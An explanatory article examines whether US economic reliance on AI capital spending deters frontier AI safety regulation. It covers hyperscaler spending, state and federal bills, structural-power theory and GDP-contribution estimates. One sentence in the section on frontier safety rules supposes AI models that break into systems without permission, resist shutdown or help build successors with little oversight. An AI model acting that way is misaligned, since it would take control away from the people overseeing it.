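# US economic dependence on AI capital spending and the politics of AI safety regulation

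## AI capital spending and the rules at stake

AI capital spending is what companies spend on data centres, chips, servers, networks and power supply for artificial intelligence. Companies report it as part of their total capital expenditure, or "capex". Since 2024 it has grown from a large item in a few technology companies' budgets into one of the main sources of US economic growth. By September 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that it accounted for about half of the country's roughly 2% growth over the past year, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*.

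The dependence argument is a political claim based on figures like that one. According to this argument, if growth and share prices depend on the AI boom, a government that regulates the developers of the most advanced AI risks ending the boom and being blamed by voters for the recession. Officials therefore leave the developers alone, whatever they privately think of the dangers, and would do so even if no company lobbied them. But the economy may depend on AI spending less than the headline estimates suggest, and officials who decline to regulate may have other reasons, such as rivalry with China, donations, or a low opinion of the proposed rules. Testing the argument against the decisions governments took in 2025 and 2026 requires establishing, for each decision, what rule was at stake, who cited the economy, what the government decided and what else could explain it. The rule matters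 a great deal because the investment it puts at risk can range from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Who spends, and on what

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest computing centres. Analysts usually add up the spending of four: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. *How the U.S. economy became hooked on AI spending* (Putzier, 2025) cites Bank of America's figures for the four, $228 billion in 2024 and an expected $344 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a technology investor's quarterly tally, lists the latest plans for 2026, from the companies' October earnings reports: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In January the four had planned to spend a little over $640 billion in total.

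| Year | Combined capital spending of the four | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $228 billion | Bank of America, cited by Putzier |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | implied by Fitzgerald's comparison with the third quarter of 2026 |
| 2025 | $344 billion | Bank of America's estimate of November 2025, cited by Putzier |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | company plans as of October 2026, compiled by Fitzgerald |
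| 2027 | more than $1 trillion | expectation of September 2026, reported by NDTV |

These rows do not form a consistent series. Fitzgerald's totals are higher because he includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, an article on a German stock-market site, uses a narrower count and gives $357.5 billion for 2025 and $679.2 billion for 2026, but it seems to leave out a good part of Microsoft's spending. Comparing the 2025 estimate directly with the 2026 plans would therefore exaggerate the increase. By Fitzgerald's count, spending roughly triples in two years, and IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports the same multiple, citing the New York Times. A Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, compares matching periods for the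 most recent year. It says the four companies spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2025 and $496.7 billion in the same months of 2026, a rise of 93%. The 2026 spending nearly equalled the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in over those months.

Alphabet gives a more detailed breakdown of its spending than most companies. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty. Power supply and cooling add to the cost of the buildings. Some hyperscaler spending is largely unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in that quarter, and much of the rest serves its retail business. The totals in the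 table are therefore an upper limit on what these four companies spend on AI, and they include projects outside the United States.

In another respect the totals are too low, because they leave out other companies. Specialist data-centre firms, known as neoclouds, build computing centres and rent them out, largely to AI developers. Oracle, an older software company, now does the same on a huge scale. IBTimes Australia puts Oracle's planned capital spending at $90–95 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, up from about $55.7 billion, and names OpenAI and Meta among its customers. When AI developers rent capacity, the construction cost appears in the accounts of the companies that build it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the developer xAI and builds for itself. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts SpaceX's investment at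 $88.1 billion in 2026 and reports plans for $278 billion in 2027. The totals also miss some spending made through partnerships. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished buildings.

### Frontier safety rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that develop them. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Safety rules are meant to keep these models from helping someone disable vital computer systems or kill civilians on a large scale. They are also meant to keep developers in control of the models, which might otherwise break into systems without permission, resist being shut down, or help build more powerful successors with too little human oversight. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation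 In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes bills that address both concerns.

Frontier safety rules are legal duties on these developers, such as testing, published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, is a typical example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a public safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the US House, uses the same threshold. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists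 its duties as model cards (documents that describe a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments.

Duties like these require staff time and auditors' fees. If a developer needed 200 extra people at $500,000 a year each, which is a deliberately high estimate, it would spend $100 million a year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* estimates that the four hyperscalers and Oracle together spent about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment in their latest quarter, or about $100 million an hour. The staffing numbers are only an illustration, but even a cost ten times higher would equal only about ten hours of that spending. Delay could cost more. If an audit or a test holds up a model's release, the developer loses revenue in the meantime, and investors may revise their expectations for the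 next model.

A mandated pause in development could be far more expensive than other rules, though its supporters also present it as a safety measure. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and, according to Crowell & Moring, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A single bill can therefore combine duties that cost very little with a power that could be very expensive if a Secretary used it broadly.

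Nobody can say precisely how large that fortune would be. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, told NDTV that slower AI development would probably mean slower capital spending and lower profit expectations throughout the industry. If a pause removed a quarter of the trillion dollars that the four companies may spend in 2027, the loss would be $250 billion, as much as they spent in the whole of 2024. The effect would be smaller at first because customers would keep using existing models, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Companies have also signed contracts that they cannot simply drop; Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. But companies build this far ahead because they expect better models, and a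 long pause would weaken that expectation.

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier safety. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found states acting in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, and California and New York are among those with frontier safety statutes. Washington instead has a voluntary accord, which six companies signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). After a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

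### Data-centre rules

Data-centre rules limit or charge for building and powering data centres. They affect AI investment directly but do not regulate what a model may do. Their backers mostly worry about electricity bills, water and land, so a legislator can support a moratorium on construction without having a view on whether AI is dangerous.

The mildest of these rules make projects more expensive. Bills in Congress would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, and New Mexico's legislators are drafting something similar. How much investment such a charge would deter depends on its size, and a company that is short of computing capacity may well pay it. A moratorium stops projects outright. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, for up to a year, on large new data centres, as ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first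 statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted development at $10 billion. If all of that money had been due in 2026, it would have equalled about 1.4% of the four hyperscalers' planned spending for the year. The national loss is probably smaller, since a developer can wait out the year or build in another state. A nationwide moratorium would prevent developers from moving to another state. It would also reduce spending on equipment, which is larger than spending on construction, because companies would have no room for new servers once existing sites filled up.

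No federal moratorium exists, and Congress has yet to pass a data-centre law. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for household electricity customers from costs that data centres create, but Crowell & Moring noted that amendments and a final vote were still to come. States and localities have acted. New York's moratorium is in force, and voters approved more than 40 local and state ballot measures against data centres in November. New Mexico may be next. Its governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large new projects on her first day in office, and some legislators want an 18-month moratorium, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

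### Preemption

Preemption is federal law or action that overrides state law on the same subject. It matters to AI regulation because the states have written most of the rules. Unlike the other measures, it can remove rules without replacing them. A preemptive law would reduce investment only if it imposed federal duties heavier than the state duties it removed. The usual economic argument is that a patchwork of state laws holds AI back, and that removing it would increase investment and speed up adoption.

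The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the result rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure measures tax receipts, not capital spending, and it covers state AI laws of every kind. The gain from preempting only frontier safety laws must be far smaller, because abolishing a law cannot save developers more than the law costs them. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, made a better point in the debate that Keith reported when he said that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. That may be true, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations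 does not cover small businesses.

Congress has not preempted state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The White House then released a legislative framework, and the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without her Republican partner.

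These differences in cost offer a way to test the dependence argument. If fear of losing investment drives decisions, governments should fight pauses and moratoria hardest and tolerate safety plans. Two events of 2026 seem to contradict this. New York's governor stopped $10 billion of construction, while the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill about safety plans and incident reports, which then died there. The comparison is loose, because a single state bears only a small part of any national slowdown and the White House has to answer for all of it. Still, the cost of complying with the Utah bill can hardly explain the letter. Either the administration feared where such bills might lead, or its reasons had little to do with investment.

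## Why governments may avoid rules that could reduce investment

The cost of complying with Utah's bill cannot explain why the White House fought it, but investors may dislike even an inexpensive rule because it could lead to broader regulation. The sociologist Fred Block observed in *Revising State Theory* (1987) that large companies need government to stabilize their markets but watch regulators closely, because an ambitious official or member of Congress may try to expand an agency's powers. Above all, these companies guard their freedom to decide where and how much to invest. A developer that could easily afford to write a safety plan might therefore oppose creating an office to review it.

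Officials need a reason of their own to share that dislike. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power that might give them one. Instrumental power is the influence business gains through lobbying, donations and access. Structural power is the influence it has because governments need its investment, whether or not it lobbies. The dependence argument is about structural power, so its supporters have to show that officials would avoid even rules that no company had lobbied against.

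### How a rule could cost officials their jobs

In his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020, Block argued that governments favour business because officials, whatever their politics, depend on a reasonable level of economic activity. A slump cuts tax revenue, makes borrowing harder and turns the public against the government. Since private investors largely determine how much activity there is, they have a collective veto over policy, which they can exercise without meaning to. Block considered lobbying and donations secondary, calling them the "icing on the cake". He disagreed with other Marxists, who tended to attribute pro-business policy to a capitalist class that understood its common interests and steered the state accordingly, because he thought most capitalists understood little beyond their own profits.

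The veto works through what he called business confidence, the sum of investors' separate judgements about whether taxes will rise, agencies will interfere and the economy will grow. It is a crude measure because investors consider politics only as far as it affects their profits, so they may react badly to a reform that would help business in the long run. For example, a rule that prevented an AI disaster would also spare developers the much harsher laws likely to follow one, but their shares might still fall on the day a government announced the rule.

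Under this argument, if a government proposed a rule for frontier AI, such as a licence for the largest models, investors would expect developers to release models later and earn less from them. Share prices would fall within minutes, and companies would trim their building plans over the following months. Growth would slow, households whose savings had shrunk would spend less, and voters would blame whoever was in office. Because officials can foresee this, they would never propose the licence.

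Any of these steps could fail to happen. Share prices may recover before anyone cancels a building, and voters may blame the companies. Even so, an official who thinks a rule has a one-in-ten chance of causing a recession may decide against it, even while believing it would make the country safer. Voters would notice a recession, possibly before the next election, and would have someone to blame for it, but they would never see a disaster that the rule prevented.

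Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, mainly argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that this process is automatic. Employers who cut back after a new regulation may intend no harm, but the resulting unemployment still punishes the government. Lindblom thought the prospect of punishment restricts ideas as well as policies, because people learn to expect harm from certain reforms and stop considering them. He had written of the "privileged position of business" in 1977. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies that phrase to Elon Musk's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory, even though the state had a social democratic government that might have been expected to bargain hard with a billionaire.

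### Why an expected rule can do more damage than an existing one

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test whether the theory is coherent. They took its central claim to be that every government under capitalism must protect the essential interests of the people who own productive wealth, whoever wins elections. They concluded that this claim is false for policies already in force. With the right taxes and transfers, a government can divide consumption between wage earners and owners in almost any way, and owners will keep investing.

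A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, and the government taxes profit only when owners take it out to spend. At a tax rate of 20%, the owner can spend $80 today, or invest the $100 at a 10% return, take out $110 next year and spend $88 after tax. Waiting increases what the owner can spend by 10%. At a tax rate of 40%, the two amounts are $60 and $66, which is still a 10% increase. The higher tax makes the owner poorer but doesn't make investment less attractive.

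Now suppose that the rate is 20% this year and the government announces that it will be 40% next year. The owner can spend $80 today or $66 next year. Investment that would have gained 10% now loses 17.5%, so the owner spends the money instead. In general, if the tax rate is t₁ this year and t₂ next year, and the investment earns a return of r, each dollar of spending that the owner gives up today brings back

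(1 + r) × (1 − t₂) / (1 − t₁)

dollars next year. When the two rates are equal, the tax terms cancel out. When investors expect a rise, the fraction drops below one and reduces the return. Once the higher rate is in force and investors believe it will last, the terms cancel again and investment recovers. This is the sense in which Przeworski and Wallerstein thought that the state may depend on capital after all: a policy that does no harm to investment once it is in place can reduce investment while people are waiting for it.

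The result applies to AI only by analogy, because safety rules are not taxes on owners' spending and the example assumes that owners keep their money in the country. A safety plan resembles the harmless tax because its cost does not rise with each data centre a developer builds. A long pause, however, would directly lower the return on building.

The point about anticipation probably carries over better. A data centre takes many years to earn back its cost, so a company deciding whether to build one must guess which rules will apply over that time. If Congress debates a bill for three years, the company may have to plan for the harshest version throughout, even if the final law turns out to be mild. Officials who wanted above all to protect investment would then have good reason to pass a light law quickly or credibly rule out new laws. Anticipation can also increase investment for a while.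 A company that expects a moratorium on new construction, with an exemption for projects already under way, will hurry to break ground. An expected pause in training new models creates no such incentive, because it could leave even finished data centres underused.

### Bluffs, exceptions and silence

Companies often warn that regulation will make them invest less, and they are often bluffing. British banks said for years that higher capital requirements, which make them fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, would raise costs and depress lending. Regulators tightened the requirements after the 2008 crisis anyway. A threat is credible only if the company would be better off carrying it out, and a hyperscaler that stopped building in protest at an audit would lose customers to its competitors. Block's mechanism does not require a threat, because investors may respond to lower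 expected profits, but it applies only to rules that would lower profits or that investors believe would.

A company's threat also carries less weight the more the company needs the government. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke showed this in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), which compares the two countries' bank rescues in 2008. HSBC could refuse the British government's terms because Britain was a relatively small part of its business. No large, healthy bank in the United States could defy American regulators in the same way, because its future profits depended on them. The American government could therefore include strong banks in its rescue along with weak ones, and taxpayers shared in some of the gains. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* likewise stresses that the state and the largest banks in the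 American market depend on each other. Similarly, according to The New York Review of Books, Lindblom held that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

By this standard, American AI companies have less power over Washington than their share of economic growth suggests. They need federal export licences and access to the American market, and they could not easily move hundreds of billions of dollars of construction abroad. A single state has less leverage over them than Washington does, because a company can build in a neighbouring state instead.

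Culpepper and Reinke also distinguished structural power that works automatically from structural power that companies use on purpose. This matters for AI because so few companies do most of the spending. Block had in mind an economy of many investors who decide separately and could not coordinate. The chief executives of the four hyperscalers are few enough to coordinate, and any one of them can tell a president how a rule would change next year's building plans. Such a warning is partly instrumental power, since the executive is lobbying, and partly structural, since it has force only because the investment is so large. *Structural Power without Structure* (Kalaitzake, 2022) criticises recent research for focusing on individual actors, where older writers focused on the economic system. The criticism partly applies here, because someone who looks only at what executives say to presidents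 will miss the cases in which a government avoids a rule without being lobbied.

Structural power also varies over time. Block wrote that the investors' veto fails during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a war, military production sustains the economy, so private investment matters less. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat of a further fall loses its force just as the public is demanding action. In the essay's 2020 epilogue, he gave the example of Franklin Roosevelt taking the United States off the gold standard in 1933. This would normally have set off a flight of capital, but it didn't because investors had nowhere safer to put their money.

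Less extreme crises may have the opposite effect. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment went together with cuts in companies' tax burden, with larger cuts during economic crises. This is some of the best statistical support for the theory, but it concerns taxes. A government that wanted lower taxes for other reasons might also have chosen to cut them during a slump. The two findings are compatible if governments defer more to business as the economy weakens, up to the point where there is little private investment left to protect. Neither work shows where that point lies.

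If fear of losing investment deters officials completely, no official proposes a rule, no company complains and no share price moves. The same would happen if everyone sincerely thought the rule a bad idea, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues in several countries and concluded that differences in lobbying could not explain the differences between the rescues. She found that the financial industry had the most structural power where it remained collectively inactive and left the government to carry the burden of stabilising the economy. The absence of lobbying is therefore not evidence for or against dependence, and treating every unregulated industry as proof of structural power would make the theory impossible to refute. Lindblom's idea that markets confine people's thinking makes the problem worse, because even an official's honest private opinion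 could then be a product of dependence. The most informative cases are those in which officials wanted or proposed a rule and then gave it up.

### Other reasons to leave developers alone

Rivalry with China is perhaps the most obvious alternative explanation. An official who fears losing a technological race wants American models to improve quickly, whatever happens to share prices. In many debates, this official will vote the same way as one who fears a recession, but they are likely to disagree about exports of advanced chips to China. The official worried about a recession would want to protect the revenue those sales bring American companies, while the one worried about China would want to stop the sales. They are also likely to disagree about a pause that China verifiably joined, because it would remove the fear of falling behind but still stop the spending.

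Lobbying and donations are instrumental power, and they should protect the companies that give money, which may not be the ones that invest most. If a company that builds little but donates heavily gets its way more often than one that builds a lot but donates little, donations are the better explanation. However, an investment boom also tends to make companies and their owners richer, and they can spend some of that wealth on politics. Both kinds of power may therefore grow together, which would make them hard to tell apart.

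Some officials would oppose AI safety rules because they believe in free markets. They oppose rules for other industries too, and would have opposed AI rules before AI made up much of the economy. A politician's record is the best guide to whether this is the motive. Free-market beliefs are enough to explain the opposition of someone who fought every environmental regulation of the past twenty years, while a politician who readily regulates banks and drug companies but exempts AI presumably has a different reason.

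Officials may also own shares in AI companies. If these shares influence their positions on regulation, officials with large holdings should resist it more than colleagues of the same party who have none. The comparison is imperfect because broad index funds invest heavily in AI companies, so officials without a stake may be few and unusual.

Officials may also avoid rules because they doubt the danger. Someone who thinks that AI models cannot do serious harm will consider even a cheap safety plan a waste of money, and may mention the economy only because it is the more popular argument. A serious incident should change that person's position, whereas an official constrained by the economy might privately admit that the incident was alarming and still do nothing. The two motives can be hard to tell apart because economic dependence can itself cause doubt, since people who would suffer from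 a rule are quick to find reasons to think it unnecessary.

These motives can easily coexist in one government, or even in one person. The dependence argument can hold when the other motives are present, but it requires that the same officials, with the same donors and the same view of China, would have regulated more if AI spending had been a small part of the economy.

### Four observations that would favour dependence

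Researchers cannot observe how the US would have regulated AI in 2026 if the industry had been smaller. But if economic dependence on AI investment substantially affects regulation, there should be evidence of it that they would not expect under every competing explanation.

If economic dependence explains why governments avoid these rules, officials should cite the economy in private as well as in public. Public statements alone are weak evidence, because an official can say that a rule "will cost jobs" whatever the real motive. A memo, leaked message or later testimony showing that an official told colleagues a rule was sensible but would frighten investors would be much stronger evidence. A private record that mentions only China or donors would count against dependence, while the lack of any private record would leave the question open.

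If economic dependence on AI spending makes officials reluctant to regulate, their reluctance should grow as the dependence grows. The best way to test this is to follow the same officials from a time when AI spending was small to a time when it was large, since a change of government brings in people with different beliefs. Even then, lobbying budgets may have grown along with the spending, which could also explain greater reluctance. The models may also have become more capable, which should make officials more willing to regulate. An official who becomes less willing to regulate as the models become more dangerous is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of dependence than one who was always unwilling.

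If governments avoid AI rules because they fear losing investment, those with more growth, tax revenue and jobs at stake should regulate less. If governments with little AI investment relax or delay their rules as much as Washington does, fear of losing an existing boom cannot be the common cause. Those governments may hope to attract investment, which can make them as deferential to companies as governments that already have it. If that hope explains their behavior, the size of the American boom explains much less.

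Finally, if the dependence argument is right, officials should retreat from costly rules when markets fall. This is the closest thing to an experiment, because share prices can drop suddenly while officials' beliefs, donors and views on China stay much the same. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 offers one such occasion. Officials who own shares would also have a personal reason to retreat, so the behaviour of those without holdings is especially informative. Block thought that a deep enough depression frees governments from this constraint, but his exception applies only once investment has collapsed. If share prices fall while companies are still building, officials still have a lot to lose from a further fall, so pressing ahead with costly rules would be evidence against the dependence argument.

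## How much of US growth came from AI investment

The more US growth depended on AI investment, the more officials had to lose if that investment fell. In the best-known estimate, posted on 27 September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman said that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Without those two categories, he calculated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. Fortune's report on the post, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg 2025), changed its meaning by mentioning only data centres in the headline. Furman's two categories also include office laptops, photocopiers and every kind of business software.

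His figure of 92% is too high even for the categories he counted, though his arithmetic is easy to follow and repeat. AI accounted for a good deal less of the growth than those categories did.

### Reproducing the 92%

A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that come from it. To a close approximation,

contribution = the category's share of GDP at the start × the category's growth rate

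If a category of spending makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25%, it contributes one percentage point to GDP growth. If the whole economy grows by 2% in the same period, that category "accounted for" half of growth. A small category can therefore account for a large share of growth if it grows very quickly or if little else grows.

Two days before Furman's post, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that calculates GDP, published new figures for the first half of 2025. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) lists the following amounts at annual rates, in billions of "chained 2017 dollars", which are adjusted for price changes since 2017.

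| | Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 23,586.5 | 23,771.0 | +184.5 |
| Information-processing equipment | 530.2 | 615.6 | +85.4 |
| Software | 780.1 | 863.8 | +83.7 |
| Everything else | 22,276.2 | 22,291.6 | +15.4 |

The two technology categories together rose by $169.1 billion, which is 92% of the $184.5 billion increase in GDP. Everything else grew by 0.07% over the half-year, or about 0.1% at an annual rate. Both results match Furman's, so he almost certainly used the same method.

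In a note under its table, BEA warns against using chained-dollar amounts to measure the importance of something whose price has moved very differently from other prices. By the second quarter of 2025, prices in the economy as a whole were about 28% higher than in 2017, while software was about 14% cheaper. Valuing everything at 2017 prices therefore makes software look like a bigger part of the economy than it is. At the end of 2024, the two categories were 5.6% of GDP in chained dollars but 4.1% in the dollars people actually spent.

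With the correct share, the formula gives a lower answer. The two categories grew by about 12.9% over the half-year, and 4.1% of 12.9% is 0.53 of a percentage point, or roughly 1.06 points at an annual rate. BEA's own, more careful estimates of the contribution are 1.30 points in the first quarter and 0.80 in the second, an average of 1.05. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% over the same six months. Equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of growth, and without them the economy would have grown by about 0.5% a year, not 0.1%. The research firm Evercore ISI reached a similar figure, 70%, without subtracting imports.

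Other estimates for 2025 give roughly the same number of percentage points, though they describe the contribution differently. The chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business put the contribution of spending linked to data centres at about one percentage point. The White House chapter *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on calculations by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, says that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It also says that investment in Furman's two categories grew at an annual rate of 28%, up from 5.5% in 2024. The 1.3% figure does not subtract imports and is somewhat above the contribution BEA reports for those categories.

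### Why shares of growth mislead

In August 2025, Renaissance Macro Research, an investment research firm, estimated that building AI data centres had added more to growth so far that year than consumer spending had, which had never happened before. The comparison is about contributions to growth, since consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP. The estimate also relied on provisional data. BEA first reported second-quarter growth of 3.0% and had raised it to 3.8% by late September, with the last revision mainly due to higher consumer spending. In the September figures, consumer spending contributed 0.42 percentage points in the first quarter and 1.68 in the second, an average of 1.05, the same as for equipment and software. In the third quarter, consumer spending added 2.4 points, far more than technology did.

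If equipment and software accounted for two-thirds of growth, so did consumer spending, and together they accounted for about 130%. The total exceeds 100% because other parts of the economy subtracted from growth. Companies ran down their inventories, and government spending and the construction of homes and commercial buildings fell. Several categories can therefore each account for most of the growth.

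The choice of period matters just as much. In the first quarter of 2025, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% while the two categories added 1.30 points, so their share of growth was negative and meaningless. In the second quarter they added 0.80 points to growth of 3.8%, a share of 21%. The difference between the quarters came mainly from trade. Importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs, so imports subtracted 4.70 points from first-quarter growth. Importers then cut back so sharply that imports added 5.03 points in the second quarter. These swings had little to do with whether the country depended on AI. If the economy had grown by 3% over the half-year instead of 1.6%, the same technology investment would have accounted for 35% of growth and probably would not have made headlines. Percentage points are therefore a better measure than shares, although politicians and journalists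 quote shares.

### Separating AI from other technology

American companies bought computers and software long before ChatGPT, and their purchases would have grown in 2025 even without it. One way to estimate how much of the spending was due to AI is to count only the amount above the earlier trend.

Panday and Gruenwald, writing for the financial-information company S&P Global, used this approach, counting information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and the construction of data centres and power facilities. They estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage point larger than it would have been if this spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. The estimate measures the size of the economy, so it cannot be converted into a share of growth.

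They also calculated, without using the trend, that data centres and high-tech spending accounted for 80% of the growth in private domestic demand (household spending plus private fixed investment) in the first half of 2025. They again used preliminary data. In BEA's September table, equipment, software and research contributed about 1.1 of the about 2.0 points from private domestic demand, or roughly 55%. Data-centre construction is too small to raise that share to 80%.

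In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens found that the categories on S&P's list added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He argued that only the difference, about 0.35 points, can plausibly be attributed to AI. The categories together make up about 7.7% of GDP, so even 10% growth in all of them would add less than one point. Data centre construction grew by about 40% in a year but added only 0.04 points, because it is about 0.1% of GDP.

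Bivens's total of 0.76 is lower than the 1.05 that BEA gives for equipment and software alone, probably because his chart averages spending over four quarters, which brings in the weak end of 2024. His baseline of 2007 to 2019 is also debatable, because it includes years when companies were moving their computing to the cloud. A different baseline would give a different excess. Furman's two categories contributed 0.24 points in 2024, and measured against that year, the excess in early 2025 was about 0.8 points. Some of the jump in early 2025 may not have been AI, since S&P's economists thought that part of the rise in computer imports came from buyers trying to beat the tariffs.

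### What imports do to the estimate

GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a server from Mexico, statisticians record the purchase as investment, which adds to GDP, and as an import, which they subtract. The two entries cancel out, as they should, because nobody in the United States built the server. An import adjustment applies the same subtraction to estimates of AI's contribution to growth.

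Suppose a $30 trillion economy grows by $600 billion in a year, or 2%. Companies raise their AI spending by $300 billion that year, with $200 billion going to foreign servers and $100 billion to American software and construction. AI spending then accounts for $100 billion of the growth, or 17%, because GDP excludes imports. Dividing the full $300 billion by $600 billion would wrongly attribute half of growth to AI, because the $300 billion includes imports that the $600 billion excludes. If companies had not raised their AI spending, growth would have been $500 billion, not $300 billion, because they would not have imported the servers either.

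AI investment's share of US growth depends heavily on whether net imports are subtracted. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve Board economists, sets out a method that anyone can apply to public data. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Each category's contribution is its share of GDP in the previous quarter times its real growth in the current quarter, multiplied by four to get an annual rate, plus a small correction for compounding. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, and net imports took away 0.61, leaving 0.14. The first estimates put growth in that quarter at 1.4%, so the spending made up 54% of growth before subtracting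 net imports and 10% after.

The subtraction is itself uncertain. Trade statistics do not separate servers for a data centre from laptops for a household, so Soto and his colleagues count only a fraction of computer imports against AI. The fraction is

w = imports of capital goods / (imports of capital goods + imports of consumer goods)

and they treat exports in the same way. This ratio covers goods of all kinds, however, and the surge in computer imports consisted largely of servers. A ratio drawn from all goods may therefore leave some AI imports in. There may also be imports that the method never looks for. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, whom Axios cites, found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, and that computer hardware was only about half of them. Much of the rest was electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, some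 of which ends up inside the buildings that the method counts as American construction.

The most thorough study of 2025 is *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). They started with nearly the same categories as Furman and subtracted technology imports. This reduced the first-quarter contribution to growth from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. After the subtraction, the contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months. Their rounded figures suggest about 15%, since the three contributions average 0.37 points and GDP growth averaged 2.5%, using BEA's initial estimate of 4.3% for the third quarter.

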